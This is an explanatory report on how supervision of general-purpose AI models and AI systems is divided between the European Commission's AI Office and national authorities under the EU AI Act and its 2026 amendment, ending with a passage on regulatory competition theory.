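# Central or National Oversight of General-Purpose AI Models in the European Union

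## Models, supervisors and the levels at which oversight can sit

The European Union regulates artificial intelligence through the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and was amended in July 2026. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, through its AI Office. National authorities in the 27 member states supervise most of the products that companies build with these models. Officials, governments and researchers still disagree about how to divide this work. Some want a single EU agency with its own powers, while some governments would rather keep more of the supervision at national level. The EU settled similar disputes over medicines, banks and personal data in different ways.

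### Models and systems

A model is the trained core of an AI product. It is a large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Users rarely interact with a model directly. A company builds an AI system by adding an interface, standing instructions and perhaps a search tool to the model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs on OpenAI's GPT models. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* makes the same distinction. It describes a model as an essential component of a system, and says a model becomes a system only once someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

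The legal definition, given in full on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, describes a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform many different tasks, and can go into many different products. Because this wording is open to interpretation, the Commission's *General FAQ* adds a rule of thumb. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters typically takes about that much, so the rule covers a wide range of models.

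A second threshold, 10²⁵ operations, is a hundred times higher. A model above it is legally presumed to match the most advanced models and to carry systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm tied to the most capable general-purpose models. Its provider (the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name) has extra duties. The main one here is model evaluation, which means testing the model to find out what it can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in this class, and the provider of a model above it can argue that the model doesn't belong there.

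The boundary between model and system is not always clear. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) compares definitions across laws and technical standards, and finds many for "system" but few for "model", often derived from the definition of a system. The AI Act likewise defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model". The Commission has had to settle difficult cases through guidance. It generally treats an AI agent, meaning software that takes actions as well as answering, as a system with a model inside, because an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and has an interface. Both sets of rules then apply. If a provider trains a model once at large scale and then releases several improved versions under new names, the Commission counts them all as one model. A different company that modifies the model becomes a provider itself only if the change is significant.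 The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

The distinction between a model and a system matters for oversight because their faults spread differently. Suppose a software firm in Lyon builds a tool for sorting job applications on top of an American company's model. If the tool marks down older applicants because of the firm's own scoring instructions, the fault is in the system, and a French authority can deal with it by examining one product. If the underlying model can help users break into computer networks, every product built on it, in every country, may have the same problem, and correcting the Lyon firm's tool would do very little about it.

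### Why one release reaches 27 countries

Under the Act, a provider places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU's single market of 27 member states. The Commission's *General FAQ* counts access through an API (a connection that lets other companies' software call the model), downloads, cloud services and integration into an app. A free or open-source release can count too. The amended text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version by the law firm Osborne Clarke, covers providers inside and outside the EU. A company in California that switches on access for European customers can therefore reach every member state the same day, without a warehouse, distributor or national licence. If the model is above the higher threshold, the Act requires the company to notify the Commission, but not to wait for approval.

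Companies can hold a product back from particular countries, and a national authority can sometimes force them to. Italy's data protection authority issued an emergency order against ChatGPT in 2023. *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) calls this probably the best-known case of assertive national enforcement. Such an order works on a service that the company runs from its own computers. It does much less once people have downloaded the model, because copies cross borders freely and nobody can recall them.

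### Five tasks

"Oversight" bundles together several jobs, and a union can place each of them at a different level. Scholten, Luchtman and Schmidt (2017), in *The proliferation of EU enforcement authorities*, separate norm-setting from enforcement, and split enforcement into monitoring, investigating and sanctioning. For AI models a slightly different cut is more useful, because evaluation is a large technical job of its own:

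- Writing rules. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, adopt the law. The Commission can change some parts without them, including the compute threshold for systemic risk.
- Evaluating models. Providers of models with systemic risk have to do this themselves. A supervisor can check their tests, run its own, or both.
- Deciding on measures. Someone has to judge whether the results call for a fix, a restriction or a withdrawal. This means weighing risks against benefits, and being good at testing models doesn't settle how to weigh them.
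- Enforcing. An authority demands documents, orders the measure and fines a provider that refuses.
- Watching for harm after release. Providers report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Anyone who suspects a breach of the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on its country's market, as the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page explains.

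The EU usually writes the rules and leaves member states to carry them out. Jancewicz, Van Cleynenbreugel and Bois (2024), in *Inconsistent administrative enforcement of EU law at Member State level*, trace this default to Article 291(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Scholten and colleagues call this indirect enforcement, because EU bodies supervise national authorities, which in turn deal with companies. In direct enforcement, an EU body monitors, investigates or punishes companies itself. Scholten and colleagues counted one EU body with such powers in 1999 and eight by 2017, and they expect the shift mainly in fields where national authorities have struggled, or could struggle, to apply EU law. Central supervision of AI models therefore departs from the default but has a fair number of precedents.

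### Four arrangements

CERRE's *Improving EU Institutional Design* (2022) distinguishes three ways to supervise firms that operate across the EU: by the country of origin, by the countries of destination, or centrally. (CERRE is a think tank whose members include several large technology companies, a fact that Zenner and Koomen point out when they discuss its proposals.) Mutual recognition, which the EU uses for medicines among other things, makes a fourth. From least to most central, they look like this:

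| Arrangement | Who does the work | Who decides | Whom the decision binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate national supervision | Each country's authority | Each country's authority | The provider, in that country only |
| Mutual recognition | The authority of the first country | Each country, relying on the first country's assessment | The provider, country by country; the other countries must normally accept the assessment |
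| Home-country supervision | The authority where the provider has its EU base | The same authority | The provider across the EU, and the other authorities, which leave the case to it |
| Central assessment | An EU body, with its own staff, national experts or both | The EU body or the Commission | The provider and all member states |

Under separate national supervision, Spain and Poland could each test the same model and reach opposite conclusions. According to CERRE, the advantage of national supervision is its fit with country-specific issues, and the risk is that authorities interpret the same rules differently. For AI models, it also means repeated work, since a provider could face up to 27 requests for access to the same model.

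Mutual recognition removes most of the repeated testing but leaves the decisions to each country. In medicines law, the agency of one country, called the reference member state, writes the assessment, and the other countries act on its report. Much then depends on how far they trust that agency and on who chose it.

Home-country supervision goes further and gives the home authority the whole case, including later monitoring and sanctions. CERRE lists the convenience of dealing with a single authority as the main advantage for companies. The approach depends on the home authority having the power and resources to apply EU law, and some incentive to care about people in other member states. If either is missing, CERRE expects under-enforcement and forum shopping, in which firms choose the authority they expect to treat them most favourably. The risk is probably higher for AI models than for,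 say, factories, because a provider from outside the EU has no natural home there and could choose one by deciding where to put its European office or the authorised representative that the Act generally requires it to appoint.

Central assessment means one assessment and one decision for the whole EU, but national experts may still do much of the work. In the EU's centralised procedure for medicines, for example, experts from national agencies lead the scientific assessment, and the Commission bases its EU-wide authorisation on it. Scholten and colleagues stress that none of the eight EU bodies they studied, including the medicines agency and the European Central Bank, entirely replaced its national counterparts. A country with a strong evaluation team could keep that team under a central system and lend it out.

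A union can use different arrangements for each of the five tasks, and for different products. The AI Act combines central supervision of models with national supervision of most systems. The 2026 amendment centralised supervision somewhat further. According to the European Parliament's summary, the AI Office now has exclusive competence, with exceptions, over systems whose provider also developed the underlying model.

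### Subsidiarity

In EU law, the principle of subsidiarity is used to decide whether the EU or its member states should act. According to the European Parliament's briefing *The principle of subsidiarity*, Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union sets three conditions for EU action under this principle: the EU does not have exclusive power in the field, the member states cannot sufficiently achieve the objective themselves, and the EU can achieve it better because of the scale or effects of the action. The principle also aims to keep decisions as close to the citizen as possible.

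For the AI Act, lawmakers answered the test in a recital, one of the numbered reasons at the front of an EU law. The wording, on the European Commission's *Recital 176* page, closely follows the treaty: member states could not sufficiently achieve the Act's aims, and the EU can do better "by reason of the scale or effects of the action". This supports having a common law, but it doesn't by itself show that supervision should be central, since the EU often writes common rules and leaves member states to apply them. Lawmakers gave a separate and shorter reason for central supervision, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 162* page, which is to make the best use of "centralised Union expertise and synergies". Whether that expertise exists is an empirical question, and the recital contains no evidence on it.

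Subsidiarity is a weak legal constraint. National parliaments have eight weeks to object to a draft law, and if the objections reach a third of their combined votes, the institution or group that proposed it must review it (the "yellow card"). By the Parliament's account, this has happened three times, and the Commission withdrew its proposal once. A Parliament working paper from 2021 found that the EU's Court of Justice had never struck down a measure for breaching the principle. Political resistance from member states is a stronger constraint. Zenner and Koomen, who want to move enforcement to an EU agency outside the Commission's political control, report that Ireland has guarded its role as host to most of the American platforms and that Germany has defended the powers of its federal and state authorities.

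### The case for each level

Supporters of central oversight argue that a general-purpose model is the same in every member state, so 27 authorities evaluating it separately would mostly repeat one another's work. Skilled evaluators are too scarce for that. Zenner and Koomen judge that most member states lack the expertise to supervise under the AI Act, and a central body can pool the experts there are. It can also gather evidence anywhere in the EU, while a national authority needs help from other authorities to gather it abroad. Providers get one answer instead of several conflicting ones, and they cannot move to a more lenient authority. Central oversight also gives people in small countries the same protection as people in large ones, which national enforcement has not reliably done. By Zenner and Koomen's figures, German authorities issued 416 fines under EU data protection law in 2024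 and Italian ones 140, while a dozen member states issued fewer than ten each. Because the worst harms from a model would cross borders, a lax supervisor in one country also puts people in the others at risk.

Supporters of national oversight worry that if a single supervisor misses a dangerous capability, or sees it and decides not to act, the mistake affects 27 countries and no second authority is responsible for catching it. A single supervisor is also easier to pressure than several. The Commission proposes laws and negotiates trade as well as enforcing rules, and Zenner and Koomen report that in 2025, after American tariff threats, it delayed decisions against Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition rules for the largest platforms. With several authorities, one can act while the others wait, as Italy's did with ChatGPT. Harm also tends to appear in a specific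 place, such as a school or a court, and perhaps in a language that few evaluators in Brussels read. Tech Policy Press' *The Enforcement Dilemmas in Europe's Digital Rulebook* identifies this sensitivity to national circumstances as the advantage of decentralised enforcement. National authorities already take complaints from the people affected. The Act also leaves national security to member states, and some of the gravest risks from these models, such as help with cyberattacks, directly involve it.

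## How the EU AI Act divides supervision between Brussels and the member states

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, proposed in April 2021, left nearly all supervision to the member states. It came a year and a half before ChatGPT was released and had no rules for general-purpose AI models. National authorities would have supervised AI systems, and a board of their representatives, chaired by the Commission, would have helped them apply the law consistently.

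The other two lawmaking institutions wanted to cover general-purpose AI, but in different ways. The Council's position of December 2022 added duties for "general purpose AI systems" and kept enforcement national. Parliament's position of June 2023 set duties for the models themselves and called for an independent EU AI Office, mostly to coordinate national authorities. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules on models with codes of conduct. The deal negotiators reached that December kept binding rules and made the Commission responsible for enforcing them. Parliament got an AI Office, but inside the Commission, and the Act defines every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission.

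The 2024 Act's split between models and systems left supervision overlapping where the same company had developed both. The original Article 75, shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, gave the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over such systems without taking those powers away from national authorities. A company could in principle have had to answer to both the AI Office and a national authority.

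### The Omnibus and the governments' objections

The July 2026 amendment is called the Digital Omnibus on AI; an omnibus is an EU law that changes several others at once. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's original proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), lists central oversight of more AI systems as a simplification, alongside lighter paperwork for mid-sized companies. The Commission reported that member states were late in designating their authorities and estimated that its own new tasks would take 53 full-time posts. It did no impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical and left no policy options worth comparing. That argument is hard to accept for central oversight, because moving a whole class of products from national supervisors to Brussels is a political choice, and governments suggested several alternatives within about three months.

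Many of those suggestions are in the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a working document that collects comments from 21 governments. The comments are individual and often preliminary, so they don't show what the Council as a whole wanted. Estonia doubted that exclusive competence was compatible with subsidiarity, since it applied whatever the risk or cross-border impact. It also asked why national authorities would be insufficient. Ireland urged the others to wait until they could judge whether a similar division of powers had worked under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. For the largest platforms, it wanted the AI Office to step in only if the authority in the company's home country had not acted. Austria expressed "strong opposition" to overriding supervisory structures that countries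 had set up. The Netherlands wanted national authorities to keep their powers over AI in public benefits, policing, migration, justice and elections. Sweden, by contrast, supported several of the centralising provisions.

The draft these governments commented on had two exceptions, for AI in regulated products and in critical infrastructure. The final law has four, and the two additions cover financial institutions, police and border authorities, and the courts, all fields that Ireland and the Netherlands had raised. Poland had asked for cooperation with national authorities when the AI Office needs access to public-sector systems, and the final law includes this. Austria had wanted to require the AI Office to consult national authorities, and it now must do so "where appropriate". Estonia had objected to leaving the AI Office's enforcement powers to later Commission legislation, and the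 main powers are now in the Act itself. Ireland's proposal on platforms failed. The changes closely match the governments' comments, but it is impossible to tell from the document whether the comments caused them. The official reason, given in the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is that responsibility should stay national in certain cases, particularly where a sector already has its own supervisors.

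Parliament adopted its amendments in March 2026. After reaching agreement with the Council, it replaced them with a position that matches the final law (European Parliament, 2026). The amending law took effect on 27 July, and the AI Office's new competence has applied since 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. The same law postponed many of the rules that the AI Office and national authorities are supposed to enforce, namely the duties for "high-risk" systems. These systems include AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and credit (listed in the Act's Annex III) and safety-related AI in products such as machinery and medical devices (Annex I). The duties are delayed by 16 months for the sensitive uses, to December 2027, and by 12 months for the products, to August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on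 AI* on the information site euaiact.com.

The division is also provisional. By August 2028 the Commission must evaluate whether the AI Office has enough powers, and by August 2029 it must report on how enforcement is organised and whether the EU needs a separate agency.

### Powers over model providers

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the duties of model providers. A national authority that suspects a problem in a model can't investigate the provider under these rules itself. It can ask the Commission to use its powers if this is necessary and proportionate for the authority's own work. Companies that build systems on a model also have the right to complain to the AI Office about the model's provider.

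The powers run roughly from mild to severe:

- Information (Article 91). The Commission can demand the technical documentation that providers have to keep, and anything else it needs to check compliance. It has to state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers.
- Evaluation (Article 92). The AI Office can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an API or even to source code. It needs one of two grounds. Either the documents were insufficient to judge compliance, or the aim is to investigate systemic risks at EU level.
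- Measures (Article 93). The Commission can request that a provider comply with its basic duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. To request risk reduction, it needs an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk.
- Fines (Article 101). The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. The Commission has to show intent or negligence and must hear the provider first. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, lower or raise the fine.

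The Commission can fine a provider that fails to comply with a request under Article 93. Before requesting information, access or measures, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during talks about measures, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Much supervision could therefore take place through negotiation, well before any formal decision.

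The Commission has had these enforcement powers since August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply to new models. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### The AI Board and the Scientific Panel

Member states influence model supervision mainly through the AI Board. Each sends one representative for a three-year term, renewable once. One of the representatives chairs the Board, a role the 2021 draft had reserved for the Commission. The AI Office attends without a vote, but it runs the secretariat and prepares the agenda. It must consult the Board before evaluating a model and inform the Board of measures that follow an alert from the Scientific Panel. The Board can issue opinions and recommendations on its own initiative, but it can't order or block an evaluation. Even if all 27 governments agreed that a model was dangerous,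 they would still need the Commission to act on it.

The Scientific Panel is a group of experts selected by the Commission. Members must be independent of AI providers, publish a declaration of interests, and take no instructions from anyone. Their main formal tool is the qualified alert under Article 90, which the panel can send to the AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class but has not been classified as such. The alert must set out the facts and reasons. After informing the Board, the Commission may then use its powers to investigate.

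The Commission may act on an alert from the scientific panel but doesn't have to, and Article 90 sets no deadline for a reply. An alert probably still makes inaction harder, because the Board learns of it and can give an opinion on it. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a provider on its behalf, which gives it some ability to follow up a suspicion.

Member states may also call on the panel's experts for their own enforcement, and the Omnibus capped the fees at the rate the Commission pays. A small country can therefore use expertise it couldn't afford to employ, if the experts have time.

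### Systems that the AI Office supervises

The amended Article 75, set out in full in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75 AI Act*, gives the AI Office exclusive competence over two groups of systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's own provider or by another provider in the same "undertaking" (roughly, the same business). The second is systems that are, or are integrated into, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act. This second group is covered regardless of who developed the model or whether the system uses a general-purpose model.

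The four exceptions apply only to the first group:

- AI related to products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as machinery, toys and medical devices.
- AI in critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity.
- Systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions, within limits that the text draws badly (more on this below).
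- Systems for the administration of justice.

Exclusive competence also depends on who is being supervised. It covers the providers of these systems. It covers deployers, the organisations that use a system in their work, only if they are also the provider or belong to the same undertaking. A hospital, school or employer that uses someone else's chatbot remains under national supervision. National authorities in all 27 countries may therefore check how organisations use a system that the AI Office supervises "exclusively".

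### What national authorities do in the AI Office's cases

National authorities no longer lead the supervision of these systems, but they keep several roles, including a duty to assist the AI Office. To inspect a company's premises in Dublin, for example, the AI Office must first inform the Irish authority, which must then give whatever assistance the inspection requires. The AI Office can also ask a national authority to investigate on its behalf. If Irish law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the judge can check that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but can't review whether the inspection is necessary. Only the Court of Justice can review the legality of the AI Office's decision.

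National authorities also have rights to be informed. Before the AI Office bans, restricts, withdraws or recalls a system on a national market, it must notify the authority for that market, but the authority can't veto the decision.

The Act's rules for sharing information about accidents are weaker. Providers of high-risk systems normally report serious incidents to the authority of the country where the incident happened, within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and major disruptions. If the AI Office supervises the system, the provider reports to the AI Office instead, which must promptly pass the relevant information to the authority where the provider or its legal representative is situated. If a system from a company based in Ireland contributed to a death in Poland, Article 75 would require the AI Office to inform the Irish authority but not the Polish one, though in practice it would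 very likely inform both. During the negotiations, Portugal asked how this reporting would work where an incident calls for action in a particular country, and the final text answers only part of that question.

A national authority can also ask the AI Office to act if it has well-founded reasons to suspect an infringement. The request must describe the facts and the provisions at stake. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of it and reply within four months, stating either that it intends to use its powers or why it won't. Four months is a long time when a provider may update its product every few weeks. A refusal with reasons ends this procedure, because Article 75 does not let the authority take over the case.

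The AI Office also helps national authorities with the systems they still supervise. If an authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system without information about the underlying model, and has made every appropriate effort to get it, it can ask the AI Office. Within 30 days, the Office must supply the information it considers relevant, so the authority depends on the Office's judgement as well as its speed.

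### Powers over systems

Under Article 75a, the AI Office has all the powers of a national market surveillance authority when it supervises AI systems. It can request information informally or demand it by decision, inspect premises, and order companies to explain their systems and preserve data. The EU's general product-surveillance law also allows it to obtain samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. It can bring in national investigators if their authority agrees, and it can make a company that broke the rules pay the full cost of the investigation.

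Fines for AI systems can be higher than those for models. Using or selling AI for a prohibited practice can lead to a fine of up to 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher, while most other infringements have the same 3% ceiling that applies to model providers. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until a company complies. Article 101, which covers fines for model providers, mentions such periodic payments when listing the factors the Commission should weigh, but expressly empowers it only to impose fines.

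The draft made the Commission responsible for the outside assessments that some high-risk systems need before sale, and let it decide whether to delegate them. Spain objected that this could undermine the Commission's independence as a supervisor, since it would be supervising products it had approved. In the final law the Commission remains responsible but must give the testing to notified bodies, specialised organisations that member states designate for such work.

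### Three cases

For example, a large American developer might have a subsidiary in Dublin, a model in the systemic-risk class, and three products that are, or could be, built on it.

| Product | Supervisor of the model's provider | Supervisor of the system's provider | Supervisor of an outside organisation that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own chatbot | Commission | AI Office | National authority |
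| A Lyon firm's recruitment tool built on the model | Commission | National authorities | National authority |
| A bank's own credit-scoring system built on the model | Commission | National financial supervisor | Usually none, as the bank uses it itself |

The chatbot is the simplest case. One provider developed both the model and the system, so the AI Office supervises both. If a Spanish authority receives complaints that the chatbot makes sexual images of real people without their consent and lacks adequate safeguards, a practice the Omnibus added to the prohibited list, it can't order the developer to fix this under the AI Act. It has to send a reasoned request to the AI Office and wait up to four months for an answer. Spain's data protection authority can still act under EU data protection law, which the AI Act leaves untouched. Italy used that law against ChatGPT in 2023, and the Omnibus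 doesn't prevent other authorities from doing the same.

A French authority can supervise the Lyon firm's recruitment tool, a high-risk system, because the firm didn't develop the model. The authority can demand documents, training data and, if other checks prove insufficient, source code. If it finds a breach, it gives the firm up to 15 working days to correct it. If the firm doesn't, France can restrict the tool on its own market and must notify the other countries. They and the Commission have three months to object. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified and the other countries' authorities must take suitable restrictive measures as well. If there is an objection, the Commission decides within six months whether France was right, even though it doesn't supervise the tool. If the problem is in the model, France can ask the Commission to act against the American developer.

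Either of two small changes would move the tool to the AI Office without altering what the software does to job applicants. First, the Lyon firm might retrain the model so heavily that it became the provider of a new model under the Commission's one-third rule of thumb. Because the firm would then have developed both the model and the system, the wording of Article 75 would put its tool under the AI Office. Second, the tool might be integrated into a professional network, such as LinkedIn, that is large enough to count as a very large online platform.

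The national financial supervisor oversees the bank's credit-scoring system whether the bank uses the American model or trains its own. The AI Office has no competence over the bank if it uses the American model. It would have competence if the bank used its own general-purpose model, were it not for the exception for financial institutions. Under Article 74(6), that exception covers only systems directly connected with financial services. If the bank used its own model to screen job applicants, the AI Office would apparently supervise that system, while the financial supervisor would still oversee credit scoring.

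Ireland raised a further variant in February 2026, in which the American developer builds the credit-scoring system itself and sells it to the bank. The exception covers systems "provided by" financial institutions, and the developer is not one. On that wording, the AI Office supervises the developer and the financial supervisor checks how the bank uses the system. If an applicant is wrongly refused a loan, the two supervisors would first have to work out which of them should deal with the problem.

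### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing risks in areas such as elections, the protection of minors, public security and users' mental well-being.

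OpenAI reported 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function, more than three times the threshold for designation under the DSA. But people often use the chatbot without searching the web. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and notes that the Commission's decision doesn't appear to separate its functions. It is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for including it anyway, as one of the "related systems" whose risks a search engine must assess. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging.

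Under the AI Act, the designation may affect other companies more than OpenAI. The AI Office already supervised ChatGPT because OpenAI develops both the model and the system, and the designation adds a second ground for supervision, which has no exceptions. If another firm builds an AI tool that runs inside ChatGPT, the tool could count as integrated into a very large search engine, which would move its supervision from a national authority to the AI Office. This may depend on whether "the search engine" means all of ChatGPT or only its search function.

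The designation also means that several sets of rules can apply to one failure. Suppose ChatGPT gives voters false information about an election. OpenAI might have breached its duty to reduce election risks under the Digital Services Act, and the AI Office might ask whether the underlying model has a systemic risk that OpenAI should have found. The Commission handles both questions, possibly through different departments. The Omnibus recitals make the risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act the "first point of entry", but leave the AI Office free to investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. However, officials need the company's consent to use information from an investigation under one law to enforce the other. They must also take into account earlier fines for the same conduct.

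### Where competence stays unclear

The boundary of the AI Office's competence depends heavily on the meaning of "undertaking". During the negotiations, Czechia pointed out that the Act uses the same word elsewhere for a single offender. Italy warned that authorities could interpret it differently and come into conflict over who is competent, and suggested "group" as a possible alternative. The final Article 75 keeps "undertaking" without defining it. A wholly owned subsidiary is an easy case, but a joint venture or a start-up in which a model developer owns 40% is harder to classify.

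The exception for police and border authorities has a drafting problem. It covers systems that these authorities and financial institutions provide "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)". But Article 74(6) concerns only financial institutions, and the rules on police and border systems are in Article 74(8). Read literally, the condition would leave police and border authorities with almost no exception. A more sensible reading applies the condition only to financial institutions. Even on that reading, the exception is narrower than the Netherlands had wanted, because it covers only systems that the police provide themselves. If a model developer builds a system and sells it to the police, the AI Office supervises the developer.

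Products that combine several models are another difficulty. A company might run its assistant on its own model for simple questions and on a competitor's for hard ones. Under the first condition in Article 75, "the model" and "the system" either have the same provider or don't. The text has no rule for a system that meets the condition one day and fails it the next because an engineer changed which model answers which questions.

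If a very large platform integrates another company's AI system, the AI Office supervises that company as the provider. The platform may be only a deployer and belong to a different undertaking. In that case, a national authority supervises its compliance with the AI Act, even though the Commission supervises the same platform under the Digital Services Act.

The standard for national requests differs between two articles. Article 75 requires "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect an infringement, while Article 75a lets an authority ask the AI Office to assess a matter when it merely has "reason to suspect" one. Only Article 75 requests come with the four-month deadline. A cautious authority will presumably meet the higher standard, but that takes time, and neither article expressly allows it to act alone in the meantime if the danger is urgent.

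## When competition between regulators lowers standards and when it does not

A common objection to national supervision is that authorities might treat companies leniently to attract them. Regulatory competition occurs when governments or agencies adjust their rules or enforcement to attract or keep firms, fees or investment. It becomes a race to the bottom if each one relaxes its standards because the others might, and all end up with weaker standards than they would have chosen together. Economists and lawyers have argued for decades about when this happens, mostly in debates about American towns, company law and pollution. Their answers depend on conditions that can be compared with those in the market for AI models.

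### Moving to a better government

The first influential theory favored competition between governments. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, asked how a government can learn which public services people want, since anyone who admits to wanting them may have to pay more tax. He argued that people reveal which local services they want by moving. A family that cares about schools picks a town that spends heavily on them, and a golfer might pick one with a municipal course. The more towns there are, and the more they differ, the closer everyone gets to what they want.

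Tiebout's model has seven assumptions. People can move freely, they know what each community offers, they have many communities to choose from, and they don't need to live near a job (Tiebout suggested assuming that everyone lives on dividends). No community's services help or harm its neighbours. Each community has an ideal size set by something fixed, such as the length of its beach, and communities below that size try to attract residents. Tiebout called the model extreme and considered dropping some of its assumptions. Without the assumption about neighbours, for example, a town gains if the next town sprays its trees against Dutch elm disease and suffers if the next town enforces the law badly. If such effects are large enough, he wrote, some form of integration may be appropriate.

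Later work has been fairly critical of the theory. *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, 2024) surveys models in which free movement alone leaves communities with the wrong size and mix of residents. The evidence it reviews is inconsistent. One study found that people moved into areas where toxic pollution had fallen, as Tiebout would expect, but another found that communities had become more alike over time, although sorting should have made them more different. Boadway and Tremblay (2010) consider the model "far from compelling", both as a description of federal systems and as a guide to designing them.

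In Tiebout's theory, the people who receive a public service are the ones who move. The main difficulty in applying it to AI is that providers can move their European offices much more easily than people can move home. Hardly anyone would leave Portugal for Denmark because Denmark tests chatbots more carefully, and moving would help little if both countries used the same AI model. Governments that compete for providers therefore learn what providers want, but very little about what the people at risk want.

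### Spillovers and uniform rules

The economist Wallace Oates treated the question as a choice between levels of government in his 1972 book *Fiscal Federalism*. His "decentralisation theorem" says that letting each area choose how much of a service to provide is at least as good as imposing the same amount everywhere, because people in different places want different things. The theorem applies to services that affect only the area providing them and that a central government couldn't provide more cheaply. The case for local choice is weaker when there are spillovers (effects on people in other areas), because a local government that considers only its own residents will do too little for its neighbours.

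A two-country example, loosely based on Oates, shows the trade-off. Suppose each country chooses the strictness s of its AI supervision. Country 1 gains b₁ from each unit of its own strictness, country 2 gains b₂ from each unit of its own, and in both cases the neighbour gains σ. Strictness costs the country that supplies it s²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last.

Acting alone, country 1 maximises b₁s − s²/2, which gives s = b₁. The best level for the two countries together is b₁ + σ, because country 1's standard also benefits its neighbour. Country 1 therefore falls short by σ, and so does country 2. With this cost function, missing the best level by x causes a loss of x²/2, so each shortfall loses σ²/2 and separate rules lose σ² in total.

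A central authority that has to set one level for both will choose the average of the two ideal levels. If b₁ and b₂ each differ from their mean by d, both countries end up d away from their ideal level, and the total loss is d². The uniform rule is therefore better when σ is larger than d. With b₁ = 6, b₂ = 4 and σ = 3, the results are:

| | Strictness in country 1 | Strictness in country 2 | Total loss |
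|---|---|---|---|
| Each country acts alone | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| One uniform rule | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Best joint outcome | 9 | 7 | 0 |

If σ were only 0.5, the loss would be 0.25 under separate rules and still 1 under the uniform rule. Spillovers add up with more countries, so even a small σ can make the uniform rule better. If each of 27 countries gains σ from the strictness of every other, the uniform rule does better when 26σ exceeds the standard deviation of the national values.

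The size of σ depends on the harm. In *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism*, Oates (2001) favours central standards for greenhouse gases, which do the same damage wherever they come from, but would leave drinking water, which is mostly a local matter, to local governments. Most pollution is in between. It affects the area that produces it and some of its neighbours, and the efficient standards for it usually differ from place to place. A model that can help people break into computer networks resembles greenhouse gases, and a recruitment tool that only French employers use is closer to drinking water.

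The example has at least two weaknesses. First, strictness doesn't simply add up when both countries use the same AI model, because once a competent authority has made the provider fix a flaw, a second authority adds nothing by demanding the same fix. One strict country could then protect all the others, which supports national supervision, although each country would also be tempted to leave the work to another. Second, a central authority doesn't have to be uniform. If it knew what each country needed and was free to act on it, it could set 9 and 7 and lose nothing, so the disadvantage of centralisation would come from poor information or politics. The comparison is also less clear in more complex economic models. *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007) finds that larger spillovers can sometimes reduce the advantage of centralisation.

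### The dispute over Delaware

The phrase "race to the bottom" is well known largely because of American company law. A US company can incorporate in any state, wherever it does business, and that state's law then governs the relationship between its managers and shareholders. In 1974 William Cary, a law professor who had chaired the federal securities regulator, pointed out that 606 of the 1,505 companies on the New York Stock Exchange had incorporated in Delaware, one of the smallest states. Delaware relied on the revenue from incorporations. Cary argued that it had therefore written its law to please managers at the expense of shareholders. He wanted federal minimum standards.

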